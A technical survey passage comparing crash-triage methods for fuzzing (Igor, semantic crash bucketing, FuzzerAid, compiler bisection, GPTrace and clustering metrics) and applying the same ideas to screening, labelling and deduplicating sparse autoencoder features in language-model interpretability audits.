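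Finally, Igor groups the runs with spectral clustering, which divides items into a given number of clusters according to their similarities. Nobody knows the right number in advance, so Igor tries every number from 2 to 16 and keeps the result with the highest silhouette score. For one run, this score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to the rest of its cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is undefined for a single cluster, so Igor always returns at least two. Igor's developers recommend using hashes of whole stack traces if they give fewer groups than Igor does.

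Igor sorted the crashes from 39 bugs in ten programs into 48 clusters. Shortening the runs with IgorFuzz made a large difference for some programs. For tiffcp, which copies TIFF images, it cut the number of clusters for five bugs from 17 to six. Some errors are not visible in the total of 48. The XML tool xmllint had 14 clusters for eight bugs, while pdftoppm had two clusters for three bugs, so at least two of its bugs shared a cluster.

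To handle rare bugs, Igor now uses the fuzzer AFL to generate more inputs for any crash location that has fewer than ten, until there are at least 50. Before this step was added, Igor grouped the only three crashes from a tiffcp bug with those from another bug. With the extra inputs, it kept the tiffcp bug separate.

### Patching the program to see which crashes stop

Klees and colleagues sorted the cxxfilt crashes by real fixes, which engineers do not have when they begin triage. *Semantic Crash Bucketing* (van Tonder, Kotheimer and Le Goues, 2018) uses rough automatic fixes instead. Its tool patches the program so that one crash stops, then reruns the other crashing inputs on the patched version. Any that no longer crash go in the same group as the first.

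The tool has a template for each type of bug, such as a null dereference, in which the program tries to use a pointer that points to nothing. For this type, the tool runs the program in a debugger, finds the empty pointer and inserts a check just before the crash that makes the program exit if the pointer is empty. A developer would fix the bug elsewhere. For one crash in the database SQLite, the developers made the program stop when it first encountered an invalid query, while the automatic patch checks a variable in a different file, much later in the run. But the automatic patch is good enough for grouping because it stops nearly the same crashes as the developers' patch.

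Buffer overflows need a different template, because the program often crashes long after it has written too much data. The tool lists the library calls made before the crash and works backwards through them. At each call that copies data, it limits the copy to one byte and reruns the program, until the crash stops. Making the program exit before the copy would be simpler, but it would also stop every unrelated crash later in the run. In the extreme case, a patch that exits on the program's first line would stop every crash and put them all in one group.

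The automatic fixes grouped crashes as precisely as the real fixes for 19 of 21 known bugs in six programs. They missed seven crashes from the other two bugs. AFL had reported 754 duplicates of the 21 bugs, and the automatic fixes left only one of them. Sixteen of the bugs were in two programs, SQLite and the web browser w3m, and no fix for one of these bugs stopped crashes from another. Generating and checking a fix took 18 seconds on average.

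These results cover only two types of bug, null dereferences (18 bugs) and buffer overflows (3), and each further type needs a new handwritten template. An input that triggers two bugs in one run would still crash the program if only one were patched. However, this method tests the cause directly instead of inferring it from resemblance, as Igor does.

*FuzzerAid* (Joshy and Le, 2022) runs a similar test without templates, by shrinking the program instead of fixing it. The tool builds a small program from the functions that ran before a crash, then deletes statements for as long as the crash persists. For one bug in w3m, this reduced 80,000 lines of code to fewer than 100. The tool then runs the other crashing inputs on the resulting fragment and adds those that crash it in the same way to the group. Finally, it merges fragments that share most of their statements. On 3,020 crashes from 15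 bugs, it reported 17 groups plus two that it counted separately, and it put no crash in a group belonging to another bug.

### Finding the change that introduced the failure

Some failures leave no stack trace. For example, a compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, may finish normally but produce a program that gives wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues group these failures by when they first appeared.

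The method groups failing test programs by the commit, or recorded change to the compiler's code, that introduced each failure. Programs that lead to the same commit probably fail because of the same bug. To find the commit, the method picks an older version of the compiler that handles the program correctly, then tests the version halfway between that one and the faulty one. Depending on the result, it discards the earlier or later half of the commits and repeats. This search, called bisection, finds the responsible commit among a thousand in about ten tests.

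Building old versions of the compiler takes the most work, but different test programs can share the same builds. Zhou and colleagues needed only 569 builds for 1,235 failing programs from version 4.3.0 of the compiler GCC.

Those programs came from 29 bugs. When the researchers ordered them so that programs from widely separated commits came first, a developer working down the list would have found 24 of the bugs within 64 programs. Finding all 29 would have taken 1,027 programs on average, because some of the remaining bugs shared a commit with bugs already found. This can happen when a large commit introduces several bugs, or when a small one exposes several existing bugs, for example by enabling a part of the compiler that was off by default. Grouping by commit can also split one bug into several groups, when different commits expose it to different test programs.

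To separate bugs that share a commit, Zhou and colleagues also look at the compiler's optimisations, the optional steps that make its output faster. They use ddmin to find the smallest set of optimisations that still produces the failure. Some basic optimisations have no switch of their own, so the tool starts from the full setting and turns off everything outside the set that it is testing, instead of turning on one step at a time. They define the distance between two failures as

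$$D = |t - t'| + D_{\text{opt}},$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are the times of the two commits in seconds and $D_{\text{opt}}$, the share of optimisation settings that differ, is at most 1. The optimisations thus make almost no difference unless both failures lead to the same commit. With this addition, the number of programs needed to find all 29 bugs fell from 1,027 to 176.

Bisection also works on unreduced programs, though less well. Irrelevant code can crash an intermediate version of the compiler, which hides whether that version has the bug in question. Developers can compensate by grouping the programs first and reducing only the few they intend to report.

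### Comparing crash reports with a language model

*GPTrace* (Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues, 2026) also uses stack traces, but replaces the hash with a language model. The model turns each crash report into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. Two traces that differ slightly therefore get similar embeddings, whereas they would get different hashes.

GPTrace makes three texts for each crash. One is the full stack trace, and another is the same trace without the values passed to each function. The third is the sanitizer's report, which states the type of error, with its own copy of the trace removed. If a function calls itself thousands of times, GPTrace keeps only the top frame. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large converts each text $d$ for crash $s$ into a vector $v_{d,s}$, which GPTrace cuts from 3,072 numbers to 64 because clustering works poorly with very long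 vectors. It then adds the three vectors at equal length:

$$v_s = \sum_{d} \frac{v_{d,s}}{\|v_{d,s}\|}.$$

It groups the results with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that does not need the number of clusters specified in advance. HDBSCAN in effect links every pair of crashes that lie closer together than some distance, then slowly increases that distance, so that small clusters form, grow and merge. It keeps the clusters that persist over a wide range of distances, which lets it find both tight and loose clusters in the same data.

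A bug may have only one or two crashes, so GPTrace sets the minimum cluster size to two and counts each leftover crash as a group of its own. These settings tend to produce many tiny clusters, so GPTrace also sets a distance $\varepsilon$ below which it does not split a cluster. It tries many values of $\varepsilon$ and, among the results with good scores for density and persistence, chooses the one with the fewest clusters.

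### Purity, inverse purity and F-measure

A tool can return the right number of clusters with the wrong crashes in them, so Herter and colleagues score the groupings in three ways. Let $L_i$ be the set of crashes that bug $i$ really causes, $C_j$ the set of crashes in cluster $j$, and $N$ the total number of crashes. Purity is the share of crashes that belong to the most common bug in their cluster:

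$$\text{Purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \max_i |L_i \cap C_j|.$$

Conflation lowers it. Inverse purity is the share of crashes that lie in the main cluster for their bug, and overcounting lowers it:

$$\text{Inverse purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j |L_i \cap C_j|.$$

The F-measure combines the two kinds of error. It finds the cluster that best matches each bug and averages the quality of those matches, giving each bug a weight equal to its share of the crashes:

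$$F = \sum_i \frac{|L_i|}{N}\,\max_j \frac{2\,|L_i \cap C_j|}{|L_i| + |C_j|}.$$

In an example with ten crashes, six come from bug X, three from bug Y and one from bug Z. A tool puts four of the X crashes in one cluster, the other two in a second, and the Y and Z crashes together in a third. The most common bugs in the three clusters account for 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 crashes, so purity is 90%. The largest group from each bug within a single cluster gives 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 crashes, so inverse purity is 80%. The F-scores for each bug's best-matching cluster are 0.8 for X, 0.857 for Y and 0.4 for Z. Weighting them by each bug's share of the crashes gives $F = 0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.857 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.78$.

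| Grouping of the ten crashes | Clusters | Purity | Inverse purity | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 3 | 90% | 80% | 78% |
| All in one cluster | 1 | 60% | 100% | 61% |
| Each in its own cluster | 10 | 100% | 30% | 42% |

The tool found three clusters for three bugs, but it split X and hid Z in another bug's cluster. Hiding Z lowered purity by only ten points because these scores weight every crash equally. A grouping can therefore score almost perfectly while hiding a rare bug. In cxxfilt, for example, bug G accounts for only two of 57,044 inputs, so merging it into another bug's cluster would lower purity by less than 0.01 percentage points.

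### Four tools on 327,000 crashes

Herter and colleagues ran GPTrace and three other tools on about 327,000 crashes, caused by 50 bugs in 14 C or C++ test targets. They took the crashes from a collection that Igor's developers had published. Of the other tools, Crashwalk hashes whole stack traces, and DeFault groups crashes by the blocks of code that best distinguish crashing runs from normal ones. DeFault's code is not public, so the researchers wrote their own version from the published description, and it may not perform as well as the original.

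| Tool | Clusters for 50 bugs | Average purity | Average inverse purity | Average F | Extra clusters per bug | Other bugs mixed with each bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTrace | 75 | 98 | 94 | 94 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Crashwalk | 1,213 | 98 | 69 | 76 | 24.9 | 0.5 |
| DeFault | 28 | 82 | 97 | 82 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Igor | 40 | 78 | 83 | 72 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

GPTrace left a reviewer about a sixteenth as many clusters to read as Crashwalk did, with the same average purity. But when every bug counts equally, as in the last column, GPTrace mixed bugs together slightly more often than Crashwalk did.

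GPTrace was also fast, processing the whole collection in under ten hours with OpenAI's model, or in about 40 minutes with a smaller model on the researchers' own machine. IgorFuzz alone would have needed nearly 4,000 hours of processor time.

There are two reasons to expect somewhat lower scores on other programs. The researchers chose GPTrace's settings on the same 14 targets they used for the comparison, although the alternatives hardly differed, with average F between 92 and 95 whichever texts they used. The programs are also well known, so the language model's training data probably included text about them, and perhaps about these bugs.

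The results for tiffcp resemble the ten-crash example. GPTrace found six clusters for six bugs, but purity was only 85%, so about 15% of the crashes were in a cluster where another bug was more common. Since the numbers of clusters and bugs match, GPTrace must have split at least one bug as well as merging some, and the count alone would not show either error. Crashwalk's purity was also 85%, even though it separates any two traces that differ. The misplaced crashes therefore probably have the same traces as crashes from another bug, in which case no better way of comparing traces would separate them. Igor, which uses the whole run, reached 89%.

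The hardest program was xmllint. Its runs are long, and those from different bugs are often nearly identical. Crashwalk produced 825 clusters for xmllint's eight bugs. GPTrace cut this to 22, with purity of 83%, inverse purity of 74% and F of 68. DeFault scored higher, with F of 75, even though it put every crash in a single cluster, which doesn't help a reviewer tell the bugs apart. A single cluster can score this well because one bug causes about 79% of the crashes. GPTrace's 22 clusters separate the bugs only a little better, raising purity from 79% to 83%. With either of two other embedding models, GPTrace also returned a single cluster.

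### Why Igor scored lower than in its own test

An average F of 72 is hard to reconcile with 48 clusters for 39 bugs. In Jiang and colleagues' test, Igor's average F over ten programs was about 93. The later comparison includes eight of those programs with more than one bug each.

| Program | Bugs, Igor's test | F, Igor's test | Bugs, GPTrace's test | F for Igor, GPTrace's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
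| pdfimages | 3 | 100 | 4 | 78 |
| pdftoppm | 3 | 80 | 3 | 67 |
| tiffcp | 5 | 99 | 6 | 89 |
| tiff2pdf | 3 | 98 | 3 | 56 |
| xmllint | 8 | 77 | 8 | 76 |
| char2svg | 5 | 79 | 6 | 34 |
| sox (MP3) | 4 | 100 | 7 | 51 |
| sox (WAV) | 4 | 100 | 5 | 68 |

Igor's developers had left out four programs with one bug each, because Igor cannot return just one cluster. Their omission does not explain the gap, because the average still falls from 92 to 65 on the eight programs in the table.

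The later test had more bugs in five of the eight programs, which may account for part of the fall. Igor's developers had merged several bug labels after examining the patches. In char2svg, for instance, Igor grouped three officially separate bugs, and Igor's developers concluded that all three came from the same mistake, which the program's developers had fixed in stages. That decision was reasonable, but it changed the labels used to score Igor after its developers had seen its output. Herter and colleagues adopted these merges, so the merges probably helped Igor in both tests.

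The two tests also used different crashes. Igor's developers scored it on their 5,531 sampled crashes, with at most 50 for any one stack trace, which reduced the influence of very common bugs. The 4,000 hours quoted for IgorFuzz in the later test would cover about 16,000 crashes at 15 minutes each.

Human judgement may matter most. Jiang and colleagues say that a person needs to check the first clustering and rerun it if a cluster still has visible gaps. Without that step, Igor would tend to leave bugs merged, and the later results are consistent with this. Igor returned only two clusters, the fewest it can, for tiff2pdf and both versions of the audio program sox, although each had between three and seven bugs. An engineer who downloads Igor and runs it unattended should probably expect a score closer to the lower one.

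### Whether a missed bug comes back

In GPTrace, Herter and colleagues prefer fewer clusters even though this risks hiding bugs. They reason, much as Mu and colleagues did about syzbot, that fuzzing and fixing go in rounds, so a bug missed in one round is likely to turn up in a later one. But each extra cluster takes up someone's time now.

Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, consider conflation the more serious error, because developers rarely have time to read every failure and may never see a bug that is grouped with another. But they also recommend running all the remaining test programs on the corrected compiler after each fix. This would expose the missed bug, which supports the case for coarse groups.

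Whether the hidden bug reappears therefore depends on which crashing inputs the engineers keep. Van Tonder and colleagues point out that many fuzzers save one input per bucket and discard the rest. These fuzzers would have to find a rare bug again. It also depends on whether the developers fix the first bug. If they decide that it is harmless and leave it unfixed, a dangerous bug in the same cluster can stay hidden indefinitely.

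Researchers who group SAE features cannot apply a fix and rerun to check their groups, so they have reason to set their thresholds in the opposite direction from GPTrace and accept some extra groups.

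## Screening and labelling features before a person reads them

An engineer who triages crashes starts by rerunning each input and setting aside any that no longer cause a crash. Researchers can screen SAE features with several automatic checks, but none is as strong as rerunning an input. Each check can also remove features that a person should see, most often rare ones.

### Dead and dense features

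Researchers first remove dead features, which can make up 10% to 50% of the dictionary in a badly tuned SAE, according to Barez and colleagues. The number depends on how "dead" is defined. Barez and colleagues suggest counting a feature as dead if it activates on fewer than 0.01% of tokens, while Templeton and colleagues count it as dead only if it never activates in ten million tokens. A feature that activates once in 20,000 tokens would be dead under the first definition, even though a ten-million-token sample would contain about 500 of its activations to read.

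An auditor looking for something rare should therefore discard only features that never activate and choose the sample carefully, because a feature that responds only to transcripts of AI agents could look dead on a sample of web pages.

Some features have the opposite problem and are active on a large share of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) sets the threshold at 10%. Such features are hard to label from examples because almost any text can activate them. Gao and colleagues examined the densest features in several SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small and repeatedly found the same ones. One is active on about 40% of tokens and becomes more active later in a text. Another is active on about 35% and is more active near the start. A third takes a large value on the first token, and a fourth, active on about 20%, tracks repetition.

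A person can read these features once and recognise them in the next SAE, so it makes sense to set them aside rather than delete them. Some dense features do seem useless. Among the ten densest, Gao and colleagues often found pairs with almost exactly opposite decoder directions, and the less dense member of each pair seemed to have no meaning. They suspect a training failure in which one feature cancels stray activations of the other.

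### Comparison with a random model

An SAE can find features even in a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of the Pythia language models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the result. A language model then labelled 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored each label by how well it predicted where the feature activates. For the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the random and trained versions overlapped. For the smallest models, labels scored lower on the random versions than on the trained ones.

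Even a random network receives the same vector each time a given token appears, so an SAE can find a feature for "bridge" and a language model can label it correctly. When Heap and colleagues instead gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance.

To separate simple features from abstract ones, they measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_v$ is the share of a feature's total activation, across its top texts, that falls on token $v$, the spread is the entropy

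$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v.$$

A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models. It was generally lower in the random models, whose features did not become more complex in later layers.

Researchers can use entropy as a screen by training a second SAE on a randomised copy of their model. If a feature from the original model has a high label score but no more entropy than features from the randomised copy, the score is no evidence that the model learned anything. But low entropy is a poor reason to discard a feature. A feature that responds only to the name of a pathogen would have low entropy, and a safety auditor might well want to see it.

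### Whether a feature recurs

If a feature reflects something in the model and not an accident of training, another SAE trained on the same model should find it too. But many features do not reappear when the SAE is retrained from a different random seed. Barez and colleagues add that common features with clear meanings tend to recur, while rare or context-specific ones vary.

The amount of training data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They paired each feature with one in the reference to maximize total cosine similarity, once using decoder directions and once using encoder weights. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.) A feature counted as a strict match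 if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities exceeded 0.7.

| SAE type, on Gemma 2 2B | Training tokens | Both pairings agree | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

The ReLU design uses a sparsity penalty, while BatchTopK keeps only the largest activations in each batch of tokens. Agreement between the pairings is weak evidence that two features match unless their similarity is also high. In one pair with agreement but low similarity, the feature from the small SAE responded to medical topics and its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with similarity above 0.8, both features responded to comparative adjectives.

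The usual quality measures would not have revealed the problem. With 25 to 50 million tokens, the SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, and in several settings the SAEs trained on less data had better label scores. A researcher who checked only those measures could publish a finding about a single feature that a longer training run would not reproduce. The share of strict matches was still rising at 50 million tokens, so the study does not show where it levels off. It probably does so well below 100%, because many features change with the seed alone.

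A feature that doesn't recur may still be meaningful. Ghosh and colleagues cite a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable features lie in small subspaces which do recur. Two SAEs may represent the same plane with different pairs of axes. Individually, the unstable features also carried little information for reconstruction or prediction, which is some reason to read them after the stable ones. Researchers can reasonably trust a feature more if it recurs, but deleting every feature that doesn't will disproportionately remove rare ones.

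### Whether a feature activates when it should

The texts that activate a feature most strongly may all be harmful requests even though most harmful requests don't activate it. To test for this, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, take 15 short texts that activate a feature and ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten more like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. They leave the feature's machine-written label out of the prompt because, in early trials, adding it made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They believe such labels are sometimes too general.

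To check whether the new texts resembled the old ones, the researchers mixed texts that had failed to activate a feature with texts that had activated it and unrelated texts, then asked people to rate them blind. The raters found 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the activating texts. They called only one of the 62 failed texts unrelated.

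In a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features tested had label scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

A low result should usually lead to a narrower label. The feature may have a more specific trigger than its examples suggest, or another feature may fire in its place on some inputs, a problem called absorption that the next section covers. An auditor who used the feature as an alarm for harmful requests would still need to know that it misses most of them.

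Many features cannot be tested this way. Tian and colleagues excluded features that activated fewer than 15 times in two million tokens. They also excluded features that stopped activating with only about ten tokens of text on either side, which removes those that depend on long context. Of 10,000 features sampled from the million-feature SAE, only 2,061 remained. Researchers should record the other 7,939 as untested rather than failed.

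### Why 10,000 tests produce 500 false hits

Researchers with a specific question, such as which features respond to deception, can test every feature. A test at the usual 5% level passes an unrelated feature 5% of the time, so 10,000 tests will produce about 500 hits even if no feature is related to deception. If 100 features are related and the test detects 80 of them, the list will contain 80 real hits and about 495 false ones, making about 86% of it wrong. The ClusterFuzz method joined so many unrelated crashes in Mu and colleagues' test for the same reason.

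One remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which makes even one false hit unlikely but misses weaker real effects. Researchers who can tolerate some false hits usually control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false hits among all hits.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls it with Model-X knockoffs, a statistical method that creates an artificial copy of each feature, called a knockoff. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but the method generates them without using the answers to the research question. Any apparent link between a knockoff and the answers, beyond what the original features explain, is therefore due to chance.

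Enkhbayar asked which features of Pythia-70M carry information about whether a film review is positive. He fitted a logistic regression that predicts the sentiment of 4,096 sentences from the features and their knockoffs together. Each feature $j$ then gets the statistic

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight on the feature and $\tilde\beta_j$ is the weight on its knockoff. If the feature adds nothing about sentiment, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. Let $N_+(t)$ be the number of features whose statistic is at least $t$, and $N_-(t)$ the number whose statistic is $-t$ or lower. For a target rate $q$, the method uses the smallest threshold $t$ at which

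$$\frac{1 + N_-(t)}{N_+(t)} \le q$$

and selects every feature with $W_j \ge t$. With $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 of 512 features passed. For that to satisfy the formula, at most 11 features can have had values of −0.158 or lower.

Enkhbayar limited the candidates to the 512 most active of the dictionary's 32,768 features because he needed fewer features than sentences to estimate the correlations. He acknowledges that this may have dropped rare but important features. Eight of the ten strongest hits were active on more than 10% of the sentences. The other two were active on about 5% and 6%, so less common features can matter too.

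The guarantee also depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the features. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, although SAE activations are never negative and are usually zero. Even with perfect knockoffs, the 10% is an average over repeated experiments, so a particular list of 129 can contain a higher share of false hits. And if two nearly identical features carry the same information, neither adds much once the other is in the regression, so the method may miss both.

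Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the features he tested are noise or spurious correlations goes too far. There is no reason to expect a feature for French cooking to predict whether someone liked a film, and a feature that misses the threshold may still have a weak link with sentiment. The 129 hits are only associations, because the experiment did not test whether changing a feature changed the model's output.

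For triage, knockoffs are most useful when a team wants a shortlist and has a set of labelled examples, which an auditor with no specific question lacks.

### How a language model labels a feature

Language models can label features without being given a specific question. In a typical procedure, *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, collects the texts that activate a feature most strongly, plus others sampled in proportion to their activation, and marks the active tokens. A language model then reads these texts and describes the feature.

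A second language model then reads the description and 14 unmarked texts in shuffled order. Two are top activating texts, two come from the weighted sample and ten are random. The model predicts which ones activate the feature, and its accuracy becomes the label's score. If none of the random texts activates the feature, a model that always answered "no" would still score 71%, so a score of 0.7 is very weak evidence that a label is good.

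This kind of test is called detection. An older test, simulation, has the model predict the activation on every token, which costs much more. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced several cheaper tests. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the switch to detection and open models cut the cost about 150-fold. In another cheap test, the model judges whether marked tokens in a text fit the description. This test is called fuzzing, although it doesn't involve a fuzzer.

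A high score on that marking test may not require the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 stored test runs on the public site Neuronpedia, covering 500 features of GPT-2 small. Almost all the activating texts were 17-token extracts with the strongest activation in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions and 0.5 for chance.

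Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. When he assumed random positions for the marks on the non-activating texts, the middle-token rule scored 0.880, and its advantage over the language models was no longer statistically significant. But a rule that only counted the marks, regardless of position, still scored 0.969. The language models may not have used these shortcuts, since they rarely made the same mistake in the few cases where the middle-token rule was wrong.

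Labels do carry information. Chen also had a commercial model predict activations on texts cut at random places, so that position would not help it. Its predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it read the right descriptions and at 0.013 when it read descriptions of other features. Researchers can run the same comparison on their own labels, and the gap between the two results is a better guide to label quality than the raw score.

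### Agents that test their own labels

A labelling model that is prompted only once cannot test its label and correct it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built InterpAgent, which tests each candidate label with follow-up experiments. It writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then runs them through the model under study. It scores the label on seven measures, checks where the label did worst and writes a revised one. In the main experiment it did this up to four times.

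One feature was originally labelled as being about knowledge and understanding of technology and troubleshooting, but texts written to fit that label activated it no more than control texts did. InterpAgent's revisions added that the feature responds to informal French. Texts written to fit the best revision had activations about 2.5 standard deviations higher than the controls.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each feature had one original label and up to four revisions, and if all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. The ranking also used the same measures that had guided the revisions. The results therefore don't show that the average revision is better than the original, and for GPT-4o mini it was probably worse.

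The individual tests are noisy as well. Two revisions of the French label had almost the same wording, yet one separated matching texts from controls by 2.2 standard deviations and the other did worse than chance.

InterpAgent is more useful for triage when it doesn't find a single best label. If two labels with different meanings do about equally well, it reports both and marks the feature as having several meanings. One such feature's two best labels were "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research", and a one-shot method would have given the reviewer only one of them.

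The system can also search for features on a given subject. It runs a statistical test on each feature, correcting for the false discovery rate, then uses a language model to judge whether the features that pass are relevant and specific. For Arabic and Hebrew, 3,394 features passed the statistical test, and six of those passed the language model's check. Controlling the false discovery rate alone may therefore leave too many features for a person to read.

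### What a million labels cost

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured costs on 26 features. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about \$5 on labels for 540 features of Llama 3.2 1B and \$45 on scoring them, with 100 texts for each of two tests. For comparison, Kim, Lee and colleagues paid interpretability researchers \$70 an hour to review features in *DECODE* (2026).

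| Method | Cost per feature | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|
| One label from GPT-4o mini, no score | \$0.0002 | \$200 |
| InterpAgent with GPT-4o mini, measured | \$0.0061 | \$6,100 |
| One label and two scores, Llama 3.2 1B study | \$0.093 | \$93,000 |
| InterpAgent with GPT-5.4, estimated | \$0.124 | \$124,000 |
| A person at \$70 an hour, one minute each | \$1.17 | \$1.17 million |

The GPT-5.4 figure may be too low, because the same method estimates \$0.002 per feature for GPT-4o mini, about a third of the measured cost.

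Labelling the 11.7 million live features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost about \$2,300 by the cheapest method, while labelling and scoring them as in the Llama study would cost about \$1.1 million. Scoring is nine-tenths of the cost in that study, so the budget depends far more on the number of test texts than on the price of writing a label. InterpAgent takes about three minutes per feature, so a million features would take about two days with 1,000 copies running at once.

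### Bad labels and bad features

A low score does not show whether the problem lies in the label or the feature. In November 2026, Kim and colleagues published DECODE, a tool that helps researchers tell which. They had three language models each label the same 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B, and scored every label in three ways. Three experts each spent about two hours sorting features into the categories below. A classifier trained on their decisions sorted the rest.

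| Category | Where the fault lies | What is wrong | Features, by expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | Nowhere | Nothing | 7,319–8,403 |
| Missed Syntax | Labelling model | The labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | 70–1,187 |
| Missed Context | Labelling model | The labels omit a topic, field or tone | 243–731 |
| Noisy Activation | SAE | The activating texts have no common pattern | 7,123–7,613 |
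| Incoherent Splitting | SAE | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 18–57 |

A better prompt might correct a label that missed a prefix, but it cannot help when the feature has no pattern. A reviewer may also need to see two features together to notice a fault. One feature activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Both labels were accurate, and only comparing the features showed that the SAE had divided the words arbitrarily.

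Kim and colleagues then tried sorting by automatic thresholds alone. To judge the results, one of them labelled 233 features with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The automatic rule classified only 10% of the Noisy Activation features correctly and put 58% of them in Well-Explained. Someone who accepted every feature above the cutoff would have accepted most of the noisy features in this set.

The experts caught 67% to 87% of the noisy features but recognised only 55% to 75% of the well-explained ones. Human readers in a hurry can discard good features too. For example, one expert initially rejected a label about things being missing because few of the texts seemed to fit, but a closer look showed that they expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted".

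The totals in the table are rough, because each expert personally placed only about 100 features in a final category. The classifier's decisions were much less accurate than the experts' own. In *Llama Scope* (2024), by contrast, GPT-4o found no pattern in only about 10% of 768 features, and a manual check of some of them agreed. The difference may be partly because *Llama Scope* used texts with the 20 strongest activations for each feature, while DECODE also included texts with weak activations, which tend to fit a feature's apparent meaning less well.

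### Sorting by score without discarding

Showing an auditor only the features whose label scores are above a cutoff would defeat the purpose of the search, because it would keep the features that a language model can already explain and remove the ones that it can't. A fuzzer's oracle, by contrast, keeps the runs in which something went wrong.

Some of the removed features will be noise, but a feature can also score low for other reasons. The labelling model may have missed a pattern that a person would see, or the feature may have several meanings. It may also be what *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* calls an "output" feature, which is easier to understand from its effect on what the model under study writes next than from the texts that activate it. Labels based on activating texts can score badly for such a feature even if it has a clear function. Kim and colleagues acknowledge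 that some of these features may have ended up under Noisy Activation in DECODE.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also found that agents have more trouble writing good tests for abstract or context-dependent features. A feature that represents something people have no ready word for, such as an unfamiliar strategy for deceiving a user, will probably score badly for the same reason, while a feature for a common prefix will score well.

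A score is still useful because, combined with the earlier checks, it sorts features by the work they need next.

| Pile | Evidence | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Explained | High score, far above that of a mismatched label; high sensitivity | People search the labels and read features on request |
| Label too broad | High score, low sensitivity | An agent tests narrower labels |
| Single word | High score, almost no entropy | A program checks the words against a list of concerns |
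| Several meanings | Different labels do equally well | A person reads the texts behind each label |
| Unexplained | Low score, even after an agent's tests | People read a share, and the rest stay on file |
| Untested | Too rare or too dependent on long context | People read a separate share |

Reviewers need to reserve part of their time for the last two piles, because explained features are quicker to read and would otherwise take all of it. Suppose a team has 100 hours, enough to skim 6,000 features, and sets aside a third of that time for unexplained ones. If the 10% from *Llama Scope* held for the 11.7 million live features, about 1.2 million would be unexplained, and the team would read about one in 600 of them.

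If the team chose those 2,000 features at random, it would learn roughly what fraction of all the features are noise, but it would almost certainly miss any particular dangerous feature. It should therefore choose only some of the 2,000 at random and fill the rest with features that stand out in some way, such as by having a large effect on the model's output.

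## Deciding when two features are duplicates

Screening sorts features by the work they need next, but it treats each one separately, so a reviewer could still read the same idea many times. Grouping duplicates should prevent that. Developers can use a patch to determine whether two crashes are duplicates, but researchers have no equivalent test for features. They instead measure similarity in several ways, and these measures often give conflicting results.

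### Four tests of sameness

The test that needs the least compute compares decoder directions. Barez and colleagues suggest computing the cosine similarity of each pair and treating a high value as a sign of duplication. This requires only the SAE's weights, not text or model runs, but it doesn't show when the features are active.

A second test compares the tokens on which two features activate. If $S_i$ and $S_j$ are the sets of tokens in a sample that activate features $i$ and $j$, their Jaccard overlap is

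$$\text{overlap}(i,j) = \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i \cup S_j|}.$$

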